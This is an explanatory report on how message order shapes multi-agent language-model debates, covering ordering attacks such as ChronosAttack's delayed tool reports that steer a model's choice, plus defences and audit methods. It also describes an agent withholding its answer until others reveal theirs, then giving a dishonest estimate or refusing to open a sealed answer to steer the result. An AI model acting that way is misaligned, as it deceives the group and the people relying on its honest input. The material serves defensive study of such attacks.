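When GPT spoke first, only about 40% of the debates ended in round 1. If Claude had ignored GPT, the two would again have agreed about 66% of the time. Claude may have reacted against what it read, or the turn-taking instructions alone may have changed the verdicts. Instructions did change Gemini's verdicts. It blamed only the other party in about 27% of dilemmas when it judged them alone, but in just over half when its instructions described a debate, even before it had read an opposing verdict. An independent baseline should therefore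 use the same instructions as the debate.

When all three models took turns, nearly every debate reached consensus, and the verdict depended partly on which model spoke second. In the order GPT, Gemini, Claude, over 70% of debates ended by blaming only the other party, which was GPT's most common verdict. This effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. A likely reason is that Gemini tends to repeat what it has just read, which adds support for the first speaker's verdict, while Claude can disagree with it.

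Models that frequently change their verdicts don't necessarily reach consensus more often. In synchronous debates, where models respond simultaneously, Llama 3.1 8B changed its verdict up to 45% of the time when debating the three main models, more than any other model. Yet 28–31% of its debates ended without consensus.

### Inertia and conformity

To separate a model's attachment to its own verdict from its response to others, Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to the debates. It gives each possible verdict $v$ a score for language model $m$, dilemma $d$ and round $r$:

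$$s(v) = \theta_{mv} + \phi_{dv} + \alpha_m\,\mathbf{1}[v = v_{m,r-1}] + \gamma_{\text{prev},m}\,n^{\text{prev}}(v) + \gamma_{\text{within},m}\,n^{\text{within}}(v)$$

The probability that the model chooses $v$ is $e^{s(v)}$ divided by the sum of the same quantity over all five verdicts. The term $\theta_{mv}$ measures how strongly the model tends to choose the verdict in general, and $\phi_{dv}$ measures how well the verdict suits the dilemma. *Inertia*, $\alpha_m$, applies only to the verdict the model gave in the previous round. One *conformity* term multiplies the number of votes for $v$ in earlier rounds, and the other multiplies the number so far in the current round, which is always zero in a synchronous debate.

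Each coefficient corresponds to an odds ratio, the factor by which it multiplies the odds of choosing a verdict.

| Model | Own previous verdict | One vote in an earlier round | One vote earlier in the same round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 1.30 | 9.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.47 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 0.99 | 5.21 |

Suppose a model that hasn't yet given a verdict finds two verdicts equally good, then reads one vote for the first. An odds ratio of $r$ turns even odds into $r$ to 1, a probability of $r/(1+r)$, so GPT would choose the first verdict 90% of the time, Gemini 84% and Claude 51%.

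If the model instead backed the second verdict in the previous round, and any other votes from earlier rounds are ignored, GPT switches about 53% of the time, because one new vote weighs slightly more than its own earlier verdict (9.20 against 8.31). Gemini switches 65% of the time and Claude 19%. In synchronous rounds, GPT sees only votes from earlier rounds, each with an odds ratio of 1.30. The same coefficients can therefore describe a model that rarely switches in synchronous debates but often switches when it sees new votes.

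A vote may lose most of its force after round 1 of a turn-taking debate because the second speaker then has a verdict of its own to defend. Most of the debates in which GPT followed Claude ended in round 1, so GPT's high conformity probably reflects first verdicts more than changes of mind. If so, asking every model for a verdict before it reads the others' messages should remove much of the effect.

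The exact percentages depend on the statistical model. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen added a term for similarity among votes in the same debate, the estimates fell from 90%, 84% and 51% to about 86%, 79% and 45%, but the ranking of the three language models stayed the same. They ran each experiment only once, so the result for a single dilemma could change on a rerun, though averages over 1,000 dilemmas are probably stable.

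Like the schedule, the instructions affect a debate. In synchronous debates, all three models changed their verdicts more often when the instructions gave consensus the same weight as correctness, and GPT remained the least flexible. Sachdeva and van Nuenen's figures show that consensus rose for two of the three pairs, although they write that it did not. The share of debates that never reached agreement fell from 17.4% to 7.3% for GPT and Gemini and from 9.4% to 6.2% for Claude and GPT.

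### When the stronger model speaks last

The moral dilemmas have no answer key, so they can't show whether speaking order affects accuracy. In September 2026, Xu and colleagues tested this on 798 multiple-choice questions about science, mathematics and other academic subjects. Each debate had one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one, and the stronger model spoke either first or last in every round. They tested ten pairings of a stronger and a weaker model, drawn from seven models.

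The stronger model's *influence* is the share of questions on which the debate ended on its answer. This share includes only questions where the stronger and weaker models gave different answers when working alone and the debate ended on one of those two answers.

| | Stronger model speaks first | Stronger model speaks last |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of the stronger model | 79.8% | 58.8% |
| Accuracy of the group | 68.8% | 66.4% |

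Influence moved by 21 percentage points but accuracy by only 2.3, partly because only about 45% of questions counted towards influence. A 21-point change in those amounts to 9 or 10 questions in every 100. Even on those 9 or 10, the stronger model's answer was sometimes wrong and the weaker model's sometimes right, so a large change in which model wins can have little effect on how often the group is right.

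The two speaking orders are more alike than they look. With S for the stronger model and W for a weaker one, the twelve turns are

- stronger model last: W W S W W S W W S W W S
- stronger model first: S W W S W W S W W S W W

The two sequences are identical except for the first two turns of the upper line and the last two of the lower, so the whole effect comes from having two extra turns by weaker models at the start instead of at the end. In a pilot, agreement and accuracy had mostly levelled off by round 4, so the opening turns are probably the ones that matter.

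Speaking first had a larger effect on influence when the models were closer in ability. On average, the stronger model scored 21 percentage points higher than the weaker one when each answered alone. According to Xu and colleagues' regression, speaking first would add about 25 points of influence with an ability gap of 10 points, and about 16 with a gap of 35. The gain in accuracy showed no such trend.

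A prompt could recover most of the lost accuracy. When the stronger model spoke last but was told to be less agreeable, its influence rose to 68.4% and the group's accuracy to 68.1%. Also making the weaker models more agreeable raised the stronger model's influence to 71.4% but lowered accuracy to 67.2%, so the weaker models were evidently contributing something useful. Even in the worse speaking order, the group was more accurate than the stronger model answering once alone (62.3%), though that comparison doesn't separate the effect of debate from the benefit of having four attempts.

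### The last answer on the page

Zhang and colleagues varied only the reading order. In their synchronous debates, ten copies of a model first answered a question independently. Each copy then read those answers and gave a new one.

Accuracy was highest when the correct answers came last, an arrangement called "Truth Last". Here are some of the results. The final column shows a variant that puts the most popular answer last.

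| Model and task | Vote without debate | Debate, fixed order | Debate, correct answers last | Debate, most popular answer last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, logic | 54.0% | 41.2% | 64.0% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B, logic | 86.8% | 76.0% | 89.6% | 85.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B, geometry | 74.0% | 65.2% | 89.6% | 74.8% |
| GPT-4o mini, logic | 82.4% | 87.2% | 90.4% | 89.2% |
| Qwen-Plus, geometry | 54.8% | 65.2% | 69.6% | 66.0% |

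Small models gained up to 24 points when the correct answers came last, while GPT-4o mini and Qwen-Plus gained between 0 and about 4. The better models had little room to improve on some tasks, but Qwen-Plus gained only 4.4 points on geometry even though it still got a third of the questions wrong.

Later answers influenced the model more, whether or not they were correct. For three questions, Zhang and colleagues collected 40 correct and 40 incorrect answers, showed a model all 40 of one kind, and gradually added answers of the other kind after them. About 20 late answers against 40 early ones were enough for a 50% change in the outcome. Alternating the two kinds gave results in between.

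Reading order also affected whether the agents agreed. Their answers were more alike after a debate in which the correct answers came first than after one with a random order, even though putting the correct answers first lowered accuracy. Grouping matching answers together seems to make agreement easier, whichever group comes last. (One sentence in the paper names "Truth First" as the most accurate arrangement, but the rest of the paper contradicts it, so this is presumably a slip.)

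On average, a fixed order was as accurate as a random one. That makes sense when the agents are ten copies of one model, because no agent's position makes it reliably more likely to have the better answer. In a team with one stronger model, a fixed reading order would help or hinder that model on every question.

### How speaking first and being read last can both help

These two advantages are compatible because the first speaker influences answers the others have not written yet, while moving a finished answer in the reading order changes only how much attention the reader gives it.

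An invented example shows how an agent can favor the last message it reads while the first speaker still has an advantage. Agents 1 and 2 would give different answers on their own. Agent 3 reads agent 1's message, then agent 2's. If the messages conflict, agent 3 follows agent 2 with probability 0.7 and agent 1 with probability 0.3. If they match, agent 3 gives the same answer.

If agents 1 and 2 answer independently, their messages always conflict, so agent 1's answer gets the majority 30% of the time. Now let agent 2 read agent 1's message first and adopt its answer with probability $c$. Agent 1's answer then gets the majority with probability

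$$c + 0.3\,(1-c).$$

For $c = 0.6$ this is 72%. Agent 3 still responds to message order in the same way, but both messages now usually contain agent 1's answer, so their order usually doesn't matter. Agent 1 has the advantage whenever $c$ is above about 0.29.

Speaking first can help an agent even when its opponent already has a position, so the advantage doesn't always come from shaping a view the opponent hasn't formed yet. In *Beyond Inefficiency* (Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold, 2026), two agents with fixed starting positions argued opposite sides of a controversial topic until one convinced the other. The agent that spoke first won 68–69% of debates with Llama 3.1 405B, 66% with GPT-OSS 120B and 58–62% with Mistral 24B.

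The opening speaker's advantage comes partly from the rules, because the second speaker has the first chance to concede. If an agent concedes with the same probability $q$ at every turn after the opening one, the opening speaker wins with probability $1/(2-q)$. When both agents were polite, debates lasted about eight or nine turns on average, which implies a win rate of only 53% or 54% for the opening speaker. Under this crude assumption, the rules leave most of the advantage unexplained. The opening argument may set the terms of the debate, or models may tend to agree with whatever they read first.

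Neither Xu and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues varied both speaking order and reading order, so the size of the combined effect is unknown. Researchers could measure it by running a sequential debate and shuffling the earlier messages separately for each reader.

### Where order made little difference

Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, tested teams of models on logic puzzles about characters who always tell the truth, always lie, or may do either. The models debated one character at a time, in either a fixed order or one they agreed on among themselves. The researchers conclude that this "debate order" offers limited gains, but they did not vary who spoke first.

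Even for agendas, the result does not rule out a modest effect. In Wu and colleagues' regression, the order variable was associated with a difference of 3.5 percentage points in the share of characters identified correctly, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 7.2. The order variable had almost no association with how well the agents agreed. Every agent proposed a full solution alone before the debate began, which should weaken any advantage of speaking first.

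Better evidence for a small effect comes from a task where the agents have nothing to copy. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gave five agents private calendars and had them negotiate by message to schedule a series of meetings, each with three participants. An agent might have to move an errand to make room for a meeting, and moving it carried a penalty. Each agent went first equally often.

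Agents that spoke first lost more privacy than those that spoke later. The researchers asked the agents after each meeting how their beliefs about the others' calendars had changed, and counted changes towards the truth as lost privacy. First speakers lost 4.71 units and later speakers 3.78, where one unit corresponds to one calendar slot. First speakers lost more with all seven models, although the difference could be chance for Llama 4 Maverick. But first speakers had about the same excess cost as later ones, 1.84 against 1.86.

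An agent that opens the negotiation has to propose times before it knows how much the others will reveal, which explains the loss of privacy. The cost result only compares first speakers with later ones. Zou and colleagues did not rerun the same meeting with a different agent speaking first, and that change might have led the group to choose a different or higher-cost time without leaving the first speaker better or worse off than the rest.

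### Orders that adapt and agents that wait

A designer can let the order depend on the debate itself. After each round, Zhang and colleagues' method, MADC, counts how many agents gave each answer and puts the most popular answer last. It uses popularity as a substitute for correctness because nobody knows in advance which answers are correct.

MADC improved on a fixed order in most tests, usually by less than 4 percentage points. Its three largest gains, of 8.8 to 9.6 points, all came where fixed-order debate had done worse than a simple vote without debate. In those cases, MADC only brought accuracy back to about the level of the vote or somewhat below it (first three rows of the table). With GPT-4o mini on logic, MADC beat the vote by 6.8 points, but fixed-order debate had already beaten it by 4.8.

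The number of agents also matters, because position can have more effect in a longer list of answers. Zhang and colleagues varied the number in four combinations of model and task. MADC changed accuracy by −1.2 to 2.8 points with three agents and by 1.6 to 9.6 points with ten.

The method gives the most influential position to an answer that already has the most support, so it should strengthen a wrong majority as readily as a right one. Someone could also deliberately reorder messages to favor a particular answer.

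Agents can also decide when to speak, as the language model in the Mafia game did. *CalBench* allows a limited version of this. In each turn an agent may send messages or pass, and an agent outside the meeting joins only if someone contacts it, so the schedule depends partly on what the agents choose to say.

Because first speakers reveal more, an agent that protects its user's privacy has a reason to let others open. If every agent does the same, nobody learns which times are possible, a problem much like that of Chamley and Gale's waiting investors. Zou and colleagues didn't test this directly, since their program assigned the first turn, but their results show the harm that withholding information can do. When errands differed in importance, GPT-5.4 Mini mentioned its own costs or constraints in 6.3% of messages, compared with 29.2% for the other models. It had one of the lowest privacy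 losses but the highest excess cost. Llama 4 Maverick had the lowest privacy loss and the lowest excess cost, so protecting privacy doesn't have to raise excess cost.

Across models, the number of messages per meeting did not predict the cost of the resulting schedule. Letting agents speak more often is therefore unlikely to improve coordination unless they use the extra messages to share information the others need.

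### Older models and newer ones

Sachdeva and van Nuenen call their three main models outdated and warn that newer ones, which reason before they answer, may behave differently. The same caution applies to Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o mini, which Zhang and colleagues used, and to Llama 3.1 405B. Xu and colleagues' teams combine older models with more recent ones such as Gemini 3 Flash. *CalBench* has the newest set, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but it tests scheduling, which involves no shared question with a right or wrong answer. None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026.

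The evidence is mixed on whether order effects fade as models improve. Better models gained less from having the correct answers last, and a stronger model lost less influence by speaking last when it was far ahead of its partners. But in Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold's debates, the opening speaker's advantage was greatest with the largest model and least with the smallest.

Differences between developers' models may matter more than model size. In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's synchronous debates, DeepSeek-V3.2 was as resistant to changing its verdict as GPT-4.1, but unlike GPT-4.1, it didn't start following earlier speakers when the models took turns. Its conformity coefficient within a round was negative, so one earlier vote for a verdict would lower its chance of choosing that verdict from 50% to about 33%.

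## How can someone steer a group by controlling the order of messages?

When GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet debated moral dilemmas, they tended to settle on GPT's verdict if they debated in parallel and on Claude's if Claude spoke first. Anyone who controlled the schedule could therefore have influenced the verdicts without writing any messages. An *ordering attack* changes a group's outcome by changing only the order or timing of genuine messages. A check for forged or edited text won't detect it, because the named senders wrote all the messages and nobody altered them.

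Some attackers can only delay messages. Delays alone moved the two copying agents from consensus on B to consensus on A, and the scheduler in the impossibility proof uses only delays to stop a group from ever deciding.

Someone who chooses the speaking order can make a group much more likely to reach a wrong decision if they also know what each agent thinks. Suppose nine agents decide in turn, each with a private signal that is right two times in three, and follow their own signals when the evidence is evenly balanced. In a random order, the majority is wrong about 21% of the time. But putting two agents with wrong signals first is enough to start a wrong cascade. At least two of the nine have wrong signals 86% of the time, so an attacker who knew the signals could produce a wrong majority that often, as long as the agents didn't suspect that someone had arranged the order. Collecting every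 agent's independent answer before a debate, as some programs do, provides much of this information.

In a round that is meant to be simultaneous, an agent may wait to read the others' answers before sending its own. If a group takes the mean of three estimates and the first two are 40 and 50, a third agent that wants a result of 60 can answer 90. The message is not forged, even though 90 is not the agent's honest estimate.

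An attacker can also steer a group by choosing when the debate stops. In the maths example from Ruan and colleagues, the majority answer was 17 after one round and 13 after two, so whoever could end the debate could choose between them.

### A chair and three voters

The oldest version of the problem comes from committees, where it is called *agenda control*. Three voters must choose between x, y and z. From best to worst, the first ranks them xyz, the second yzx, and the third zxy. Two of the three prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. The committee votes on one pair, then votes between the winner and the remaining option. The chair has no vote and only decides which pair comes first.

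| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| y against z | y | x against y | x |
| z against x | z | y against z | y |
| x against y | x | z against x | z |

A chair who wants x to win needs to eliminate z, the only option that beats x. The chair does this by putting z against y in the first vote, which y wins. Everyone votes honestly and a majority supports each result, yet the chair can make any of the three options win by choosing the order of the votes.

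Voters who anticipate this can vote tactically. In the first row, they know that y would lose to x in the second vote and z would beat x, so they are really choosing between x and z. The second voter prefers z to x and so votes for z over y, despite ranking y higher, and z wins. But a chair who expects tactical voting can put x against z first and leave y for the second vote. If z wins the first vote, it will lose to y, so the first vote is really between x and y, and x wins.

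The chair's power depends on the cycle, because if one option beats each of the others, sincere voters elect it whatever the order of the votes. Cycles are uncommon in small groups with unrelated preferences. If three voters each pick one of the six possible rankings at random, 12 of the 216 combinations (about 5.6%) produce a cycle.

A chair can steer a committee's ranking without knowing how people will vote. *Agenda-manipulation in ranking* (Curello and Sinander, 2020) studies a committee that ranks all the options by voting on pairs that the chair selects. If voters' choices don't depend on earlier votes, the chair can always reach a ranking that they couldn't clearly improve even if they knew every vote in advance. To find the top option, the chair can start with their two least favourite options, put the winner against the third least favourite, and so on. A chair who prefers x, then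 y, then z would start with y against z, as in the first row. Once the committee has placed y above z and x above y, the rules place x above z without a vote, although two of the three voters prefer z to x. A program is in the chair's position when it ranks answers by asking a panel of language models to compare them in pairs.

### Why a ledger can't always put "received first" first

The same cycle limits what a group can do to prevent ordering attacks. Suppose three computers keep a *ledger*, a shared record that lists messages in one agreed order. A natural rule is to list one message before another if most of the computers received it first. But messages travel at different speeds, so the computers may receive them in the orders x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y. Most of the computers received x before y, y before z, and z before x, so no list can follow the rule for all three pairs.

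Suppose a system must place one message before another whenever at least a share $\gamma$ of its computers received it first. Kelkar, Zhang and colleagues (2020) prove in *Order-Fairness for Byzantine Consensus* that if delays can be long enough, no system can guarantee this, even when $\gamma$ is a large majority. Take $n$ computers and $n$ messages, and let each computer receive the messages in the same circular order, starting one place further along than the previous computer. All but one of the computers then receive message 1 before message 2, all but one receive message 2 before message 3, and so on round to the last message before message 1. No single order can satisfy all of these majorities, so the rule can't be guaranteed for any $\gamma$ up to $(n-1)/n$.

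Uneven delays can cause this without an attacker. Requiring unanimity also fails if even one computer might lie. For each pair of neighbouring messages, the single dissenter could be lying, in which case all the computers received the two messages in the same order. The honest computers can't tell which dissenter is lying, so they have to keep the order the others reported for every pair, which recreates the cycle.

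Designers have adopted weaker rules instead. Under *batch-order fairness*, if enough computers received one message before another, the first must not end up in a later batch than the second. Messages in a cycle all go into the same batch, so the ledger never breaks the rule. *Approximate-order fairness* applies only to messages that arrived more than some minimum time apart. Under a third rule, if every honest computer's timestamp for one message is earlier than any honest computer's timestamp for another, the ledger must list the first message before the second. If the timestamps overlap, either order is allowed.

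The batch rule leaves a gap, because a ledger still has to list the messages within a batch in some order. *Adversary-Augmented Simulation for Fairness Evaluation and Defense in Hyperledger Fabric* (2025) points out that the rule gives no protection there. It also takes more honest members than ordinary agreement. With messages that may be late, Kelkar and colleagues' protocols tolerate $f$ Byzantine computers only if

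$$n > \frac{4f}{2\gamma-1}.$$

For $f=15$ and $\gamma=0.8$, that means at least 101 computers, compared with 46 for ordinary agreement.

An outsider can exploit the gap even when every computer is honest. *Condorcet Attack Against Fair Transaction Ordering* (Vafadar and Khabbazian, 2023) describes the Condorcet attack, in which the attacker sends two valid messages, A and B, to different computers at different times. Suppose honest users send messages 1, 2 and 3, and all the computers receive them in that order.

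| Computers | Order received |
|---|---|
| First third | A, B, 1, 2, 3 |
| Second third | B, 1, 2, 3, A |
| Last third | 1, 2, 3, A, B |

Most computers received A before B, B before 1, and 3 before A, so all five messages are now in one cycle and go into one batch. If the system sorts batches alphabetically, as one early protocol's designers suggested, message 3 may come before message 1, although every computer received 3 after 1.

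Newer systems are designed to limit cycles rather than eliminate them. *Breaking Cycles for Scalable Fair Ordering in Blockchain Systems* (He, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), presented in September, describes FlashOrder, which gives each message an approximate position on a line, groups nearby messages, and sorts within and between the groups. In a simulated attack, the most displaced message was 34 positions from its proper place, compared with 301 and 287 in two older systems. FlashOrder still follows the batch rule, so the smaller displacement does not mean a stronger guarantee.

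An attacker can also deliver genuine messages to the wrong conversation. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Composition of Byzantine Agreements Under Reorder Attacks*, consider several agreement protocols running side by side, where an attacker corrupts $t$ members and can swap messages between runs on $c$ communication channels. If the runs have no shared labels, the group can be safe only if

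$$n > \max(3t,\; 2c+2t+1).$$

With one corrupt member and one corrupt channel, the group needs six members instead of the usual four. A program that runs several debates at once can avoid most of this problem by giving each message a signed label that identifies its debate and round. An attacker could still delay a labelled message but couldn't pass it off as part of another debate.

### Front-running on blockchains

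People make money from ordering attacks on *blockchains*, which are ledgers kept by computers whose operators don't trust each other. Many entries are trades, and each trade changes the price for the next one. In *front-running*, someone who sees a pending trade gets their own trade processed before it. In a *sandwich attack*, the attacker buys just before the victim does, which pushes up the price, and sells just after.

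*The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025) describes an attack on the Ethereum blockchain on 10 May 2025. A trader paid 0.83 units of Ethereum's currency for a token called RATO. The attacker bought RATO immediately before the trader's purchase and sold it immediately afterwards, making roughly $130 before fees. The trader received 157 million tokens instead of 167 million. Attacks like this averaged more than 4,400 a day between October 2022 and September 2024.

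Many blockchains now hide pending trades or restrict how their computers may order them. In *No Place to Hide*, Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026) measured how well this worked between July 2023 and June 2026. On Solana, which has no public waiting area for trades, they counted 28.0 million sandwich attacks, which earned the attackers $345 million after fees. They found no persistent attackers on two other blockchains with protections, though one had been running for less than a year.

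Tron processes trades in order of arrival, so nobody can pay to go first, yet twelve bots carried out 38,567 sandwich attacks there. The pattern fits bots that spot a pending trade and use a faster connection to get their own trade to the computer building the next block first. A first-come, first-served rule stops whoever keeps the ledger from reordering trades, but it gives an advantage to whoever has the fastest connection.

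Front-running is unlawful in traditional finance. ESMA's *Maximal Extractable Value* (2025), an analysis by the EU's markets regulator, concludes that the countermeasures blockchains have deployed so far don't solve the problem. The comparison with debating agents is limited, though, because the order of trades is bound to matter when each one moves the price, whereas agents that discuss a question could in principle reach the same answer in any order.

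### Delaying a model's evidence

In September, Vashagh (2026) tested in *ChronosAttack* whether delays alone can change a language model's decision. The model read reports from three tools, then chose between options A, B and C. The attacker could delay reports for a limited time but couldn't edit, add, remove or speed up reports. The model's instructions were to consider all the evidence together and not to treat arrival order as a sign of importance.

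In one scenario, the model chose a provider for cloud backups. Reports on reliability, risk and cost normally arrived in that order, and a delay of 136 milliseconds moved the reliability report to the end. In the other scenario, the model chose a shipping partner, and a delay of 66 milliseconds swapped the first two reports. The table gives the share of runs in which each model chose A, the attacker's target. Each figure is based on 30 runs.

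| Model | Backup, normal order | Backup, with delay | Shipping, normal order | Shipping, with delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 83.3% | 10.0% | 66.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.7% | 93.3% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 6.7% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 6.7% | 100% | 80.0% |

GPT moved strongly toward the target in both scenarios. Gemini moved just as far in the backup scenario, but away from the target. DeepSeek's results shifted by only two runs out of 30 in each scenario, which could easily be chance. Vashagh found the delays by experimenting on the GPT model and applied them unchanged to the others, so an attacker who tuned them to each model might do better.

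Reading order alone explains some of these shifts. When Vashagh put all three backup reports into a single prompt and changed only their order, Claude went from choosing A in none of ten runs to all ten, GPT from one to six, and even DeepSeek from none to five. Gemini chose A every time in both orders, so its reversal seems to depend on getting the reports one at a time and making a provisional choice after each.

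Longer delays weren't reliably more effective than short ones. An attacker can swap two reports by delaying the first just slightly longer than the natural gap between them. If two tools usually answer within a few milliseconds of each other, ordinary network variation could swap their reports without an attacker.

The experiment tested a single agent with two scenarios and three reports, so it doesn't establish that delays can steer a group. That inference is still reasonable, because reading peers' answers as they arrive is much like reading tool reports. The effect could be smaller in a group if different models shift in opposite directions and the shifts cancel out, as might happen with GPT and Gemini, or larger if one agent's changed answer persuades the rest.

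### Waiting for everyone, or trying every order

Vashagh tested two defences. The first is a barrier with a fixed reading order, so the program waits for all the reports and then always presents them in the same order. Under this defence, GPT and Claude never chose A in 15 runs of each scenario. Gemini always chose A, but it had also done so under the normal order, so the choice was its own preference rather than the attacker's influence.

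With a barrier, the system's designer controls the reading order, not the attacker. Vashagh's program used the normal order. If it had put reliability last, Claude would probably have chosen A every time, as it did in the single-prompt test. Shuffling the order for each question prevents one source from always having an advantage, but the same question may then get different answers on different days.

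A barrier slows the group down and lets an attacker stop the group completely by delaying a message forever. A time limit prevents this, but the attacker can then hold back an unwelcome message until just after the deadline.

The second defence runs the decision once for each of the six possible orders. It accepts an answer if at least four of the six runs agree, and otherwise abstains. In the backup scenario, Claude's runs split three to three between A and B in all ten trials, so the program abstained every time. Abstaining is useful here because it reveals that the order of the evidence was deciding the answer. But someone then has to settle the question another way, and a group that abstains often may not be much help.

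Two defences can both block the attacker and still give different answers. In the shipping scenario, Gemini chose A in all 15 runs with the barrier. When it voted over all six orders, it chose another option in eight of ten trials and abstained in the other two. Neither result shows which partner was better.

The number of possible orders grows too quickly to try them all. Three messages have 6 orders, five have 120 and ten have more than 3.6 million, so someone steering a larger group would have to test a random sample. Testing another reading order takes one more call to the model, while testing another speaking order requires running a whole new debate.

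### Drawing the order at random

A random speaking order stops anyone from choosing who benefits from going first, though going first still has an effect. In the voting cycle above, picking the first pair at random gives each option a one-in-three chance of winning. The result of any single run still depends on luck, and the group needs proof that nobody redrew the order until they got one they liked.

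On a ledger, randomness can remove most of the advantage of a fast connection. *Equal Opportunity* (Zhang, Ni and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that adds a secret random amount to each message's timestamp before sorting. Suppose the amount is between 0 and 2 seconds, with every value equally likely. A message with a 50-millisecond head start, which would otherwise always come first, then comes first only about 52.5% of the time. A message with a head start of more than 2 seconds still always comes first.

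More randomness gives messages sent at the same moment more equal chances of coming first, but it also scrambles the order of messages sent at different times. It also slows the system, multiplying the typical delay and the longest delays by 1.12 to 1.42 in tests across 12 cities.

Zhang, Ni and colleagues give a small example of a sandwich attack. The attacker makes $800 if their two trades land on either side of the victim's in the right order, loses $400 if they land there in reverse order, and otherwise breaks even. If all six orders of the three trades are equally likely, the attacker's average gain falls from $800 to about $67, which may no longer cover the fees.

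Randomizing the message order doesn't prevent someone from stopping a debate at a moment that suits them. The simplest remedy is to set the number of rounds, or an automatic stopping rule, before the first agent speaks.

### Sealing answers until everyone has answered

To stop an agent from waiting to see the others' answers, a group can have everyone seal their answers first and open them together. This is *commit and reveal*. Each agent's software takes its answer $a$, adds a random string $r$, and publishes

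$$c = H(a, r),$$

where $H$ is a *hash function*, which turns any text into a short code that nobody can feasibly reverse or match with a different text. Once every code is in, the agents publish $a$ and $r$, and anyone can recompute the code to check that the answer hasn't changed. Without the random string, an observer could hash each likely answer and see which one matches.

If one trusted program runs the whole debate, it can get the same result as commit and reveal by holding back all the answers until the last one arrives. Commit and reveal is worth the extra exchange of messages when the agents belong to different owners, or when nobody wants to trust the program.

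An agent can still steer the result by refusing to open its sealed answer. Suppose the third agent in the earlier example has sealed an answer of 90, and the others then reveal 40 and 50. It can open its answer, which makes the mean 60, or claim a technical fault, which leaves a mean of 45 from the other two. It can therefore choose between two results, though it can no longer pick any result it likes. If $k$ agents work together and open their answers last, they can choose which of them to open, which gives them up to $2^k$ possible results.

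Repeating the round without the missing agent doesn't help much, because an agent can then refuse to answer to get a second chance at a better result. Counting a missing answer as a default value still lets the agent choose between answering and having the default counted. Fines can discourage refusals, but they also punish agents that crashed.

A better solution is to let the group decrypt the answers without help from the agents that wrote them. Each agent encrypts its answer so that any $f+1$ members can decrypt it together. In a group of $3f+1$ with at most $f$ Byzantine members, the honest members can decrypt every answer on time, and the Byzantine members are too few to decrypt any early. This requires more complicated cryptography, and the guarantee fails completely if more than $f$ members collude.

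Sealing a message hides its contents but not its existence, sender or timing. Vafadar and Khabbazian note that sealing can't stop an attacker who only wants to be first, whatever the others have written. Partial secrecy can also fail when two services hide different details of the same pending trade. Heimbach and colleagues explain how someone who watches two such Ethereum services could match their entries and learn more than either discloses.

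The order also has to be final before anyone opens the messages. Ethereum occasionally discards a block of trades after broadcasting it, which exposes private trades that then have to wait for another block. Heimbach and colleagues found 2,875 such trades that attackers later sandwiched. A debate has the same weakness if a program reveals the sealed answers, hits an error and reruns the round, because every agent can then revise its answer after seeing the others'.

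## How can an auditor measure whether the schedule decided the outcome?

A transcript records what a group decided under one schedule, but not what the same agents would have decided under another. An auditor who suspects that the order mattered has to run the group again, but language models often answer the same prompt differently on a second run. If a group approves a loan application in one speaking order and rejects it in another, the order may be responsible, or the decision might have changed even if the order had stayed the same.

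*Schedule sensitivity* is the share of cases whose outcome changes with the schedule, beyond the changes that repeated runs show anyway.

### Running the test

Suppose four language models discuss 200 loan applications in a fixed speaking order. The auditor first asks each model about each application alone, with the same instructions it gets in the discussion. These answers are the independent baseline, which the auditor needs to recognise an error cascade. The auditor then runs the same applications under another speaking order, and finally repeats both runs with nothing changed. The results below are invented.

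| Runs compared | Applications with different decisions |
|---|---|
| Original order and new order | 42 (21%) |
| Original order, run twice | 14 (7%) |
| New order, run twice | 18 (9%) |

Ordinary variation averages 8%, so the schedule sensitivity is 21% − 8% = 13%.

To see why both orders need a second run, suppose the group approves a particular application with probability $p$ in the original order and $q$ in the new one. Subtracting the average variation within the two orders from the disagreement between them gives

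$$p(1-q)+q(1-p)-\tfrac12\big[2p(1-p)+2q(1-q)\big]=(p-q)^2,$$

which is zero only if the order makes no difference. If the auditor reruns only the original order, the result is $(q-p)(1-2p)$ instead. That is zero whenever $p=\tfrac12$, however large the effect, and it can even be negative. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, give the example of a case that succeeds half the time in one condition and 60% of the time in another. Runs from different conditions then disagree exactly as often as two runs from the first.

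Squaring also makes partial shifts look small. An application that moves from a 20% to an 80% chance of approval adds only 0.36 of a case to the total. A sensitivity of 13% could therefore mean that 13% of applications flip completely or that a larger share shift partway. An auditor can tell which only by running each application more times.

The number of runs with different orders must equal the number of plain reruns. If a group approves an application 90% of the time, two runs disagree 18% of the time, but six runs include at least one disagreement 47% of the time. Comparing six orders with two plain reruns would therefore make ordinary variation look like an effect of the schedule.

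In Vashagh's experiments, DeepSeek V4 Flash chose the attacker's target in 13.3% of one set of runs and 33.3% of another, even though the shipping reports were in their normal order in both. This ordinary variation was three times as large as the shift that followed the attacker's delay.

### Is the order really the same?

A program can change the order without anyone intending it. Bounite and Iklassov studied Agent Security Bench, which tests whether an attacker's planted instruction gets an agent to call a harmful tool. Two runs with Llama 3.1 8B gave different verdicts in 59 of 400 cases, although the model, the attacks and the server were the same. The benchmark's program stored the tool names in a Python set, and Python lists a set's items in an order that depends on a random number generated at start-up, so the position of the attacker's tool in the agent's list changed between runs.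 A debate program that stored messages this way could also change the order in which agents read them.

Fixing the random number made every rerun identical, so on a server with no variation of its own, any change in the verdict must come from whatever the auditor changed. But it also fixes one arbitrary order, so a repeatable result can still depend on that order.

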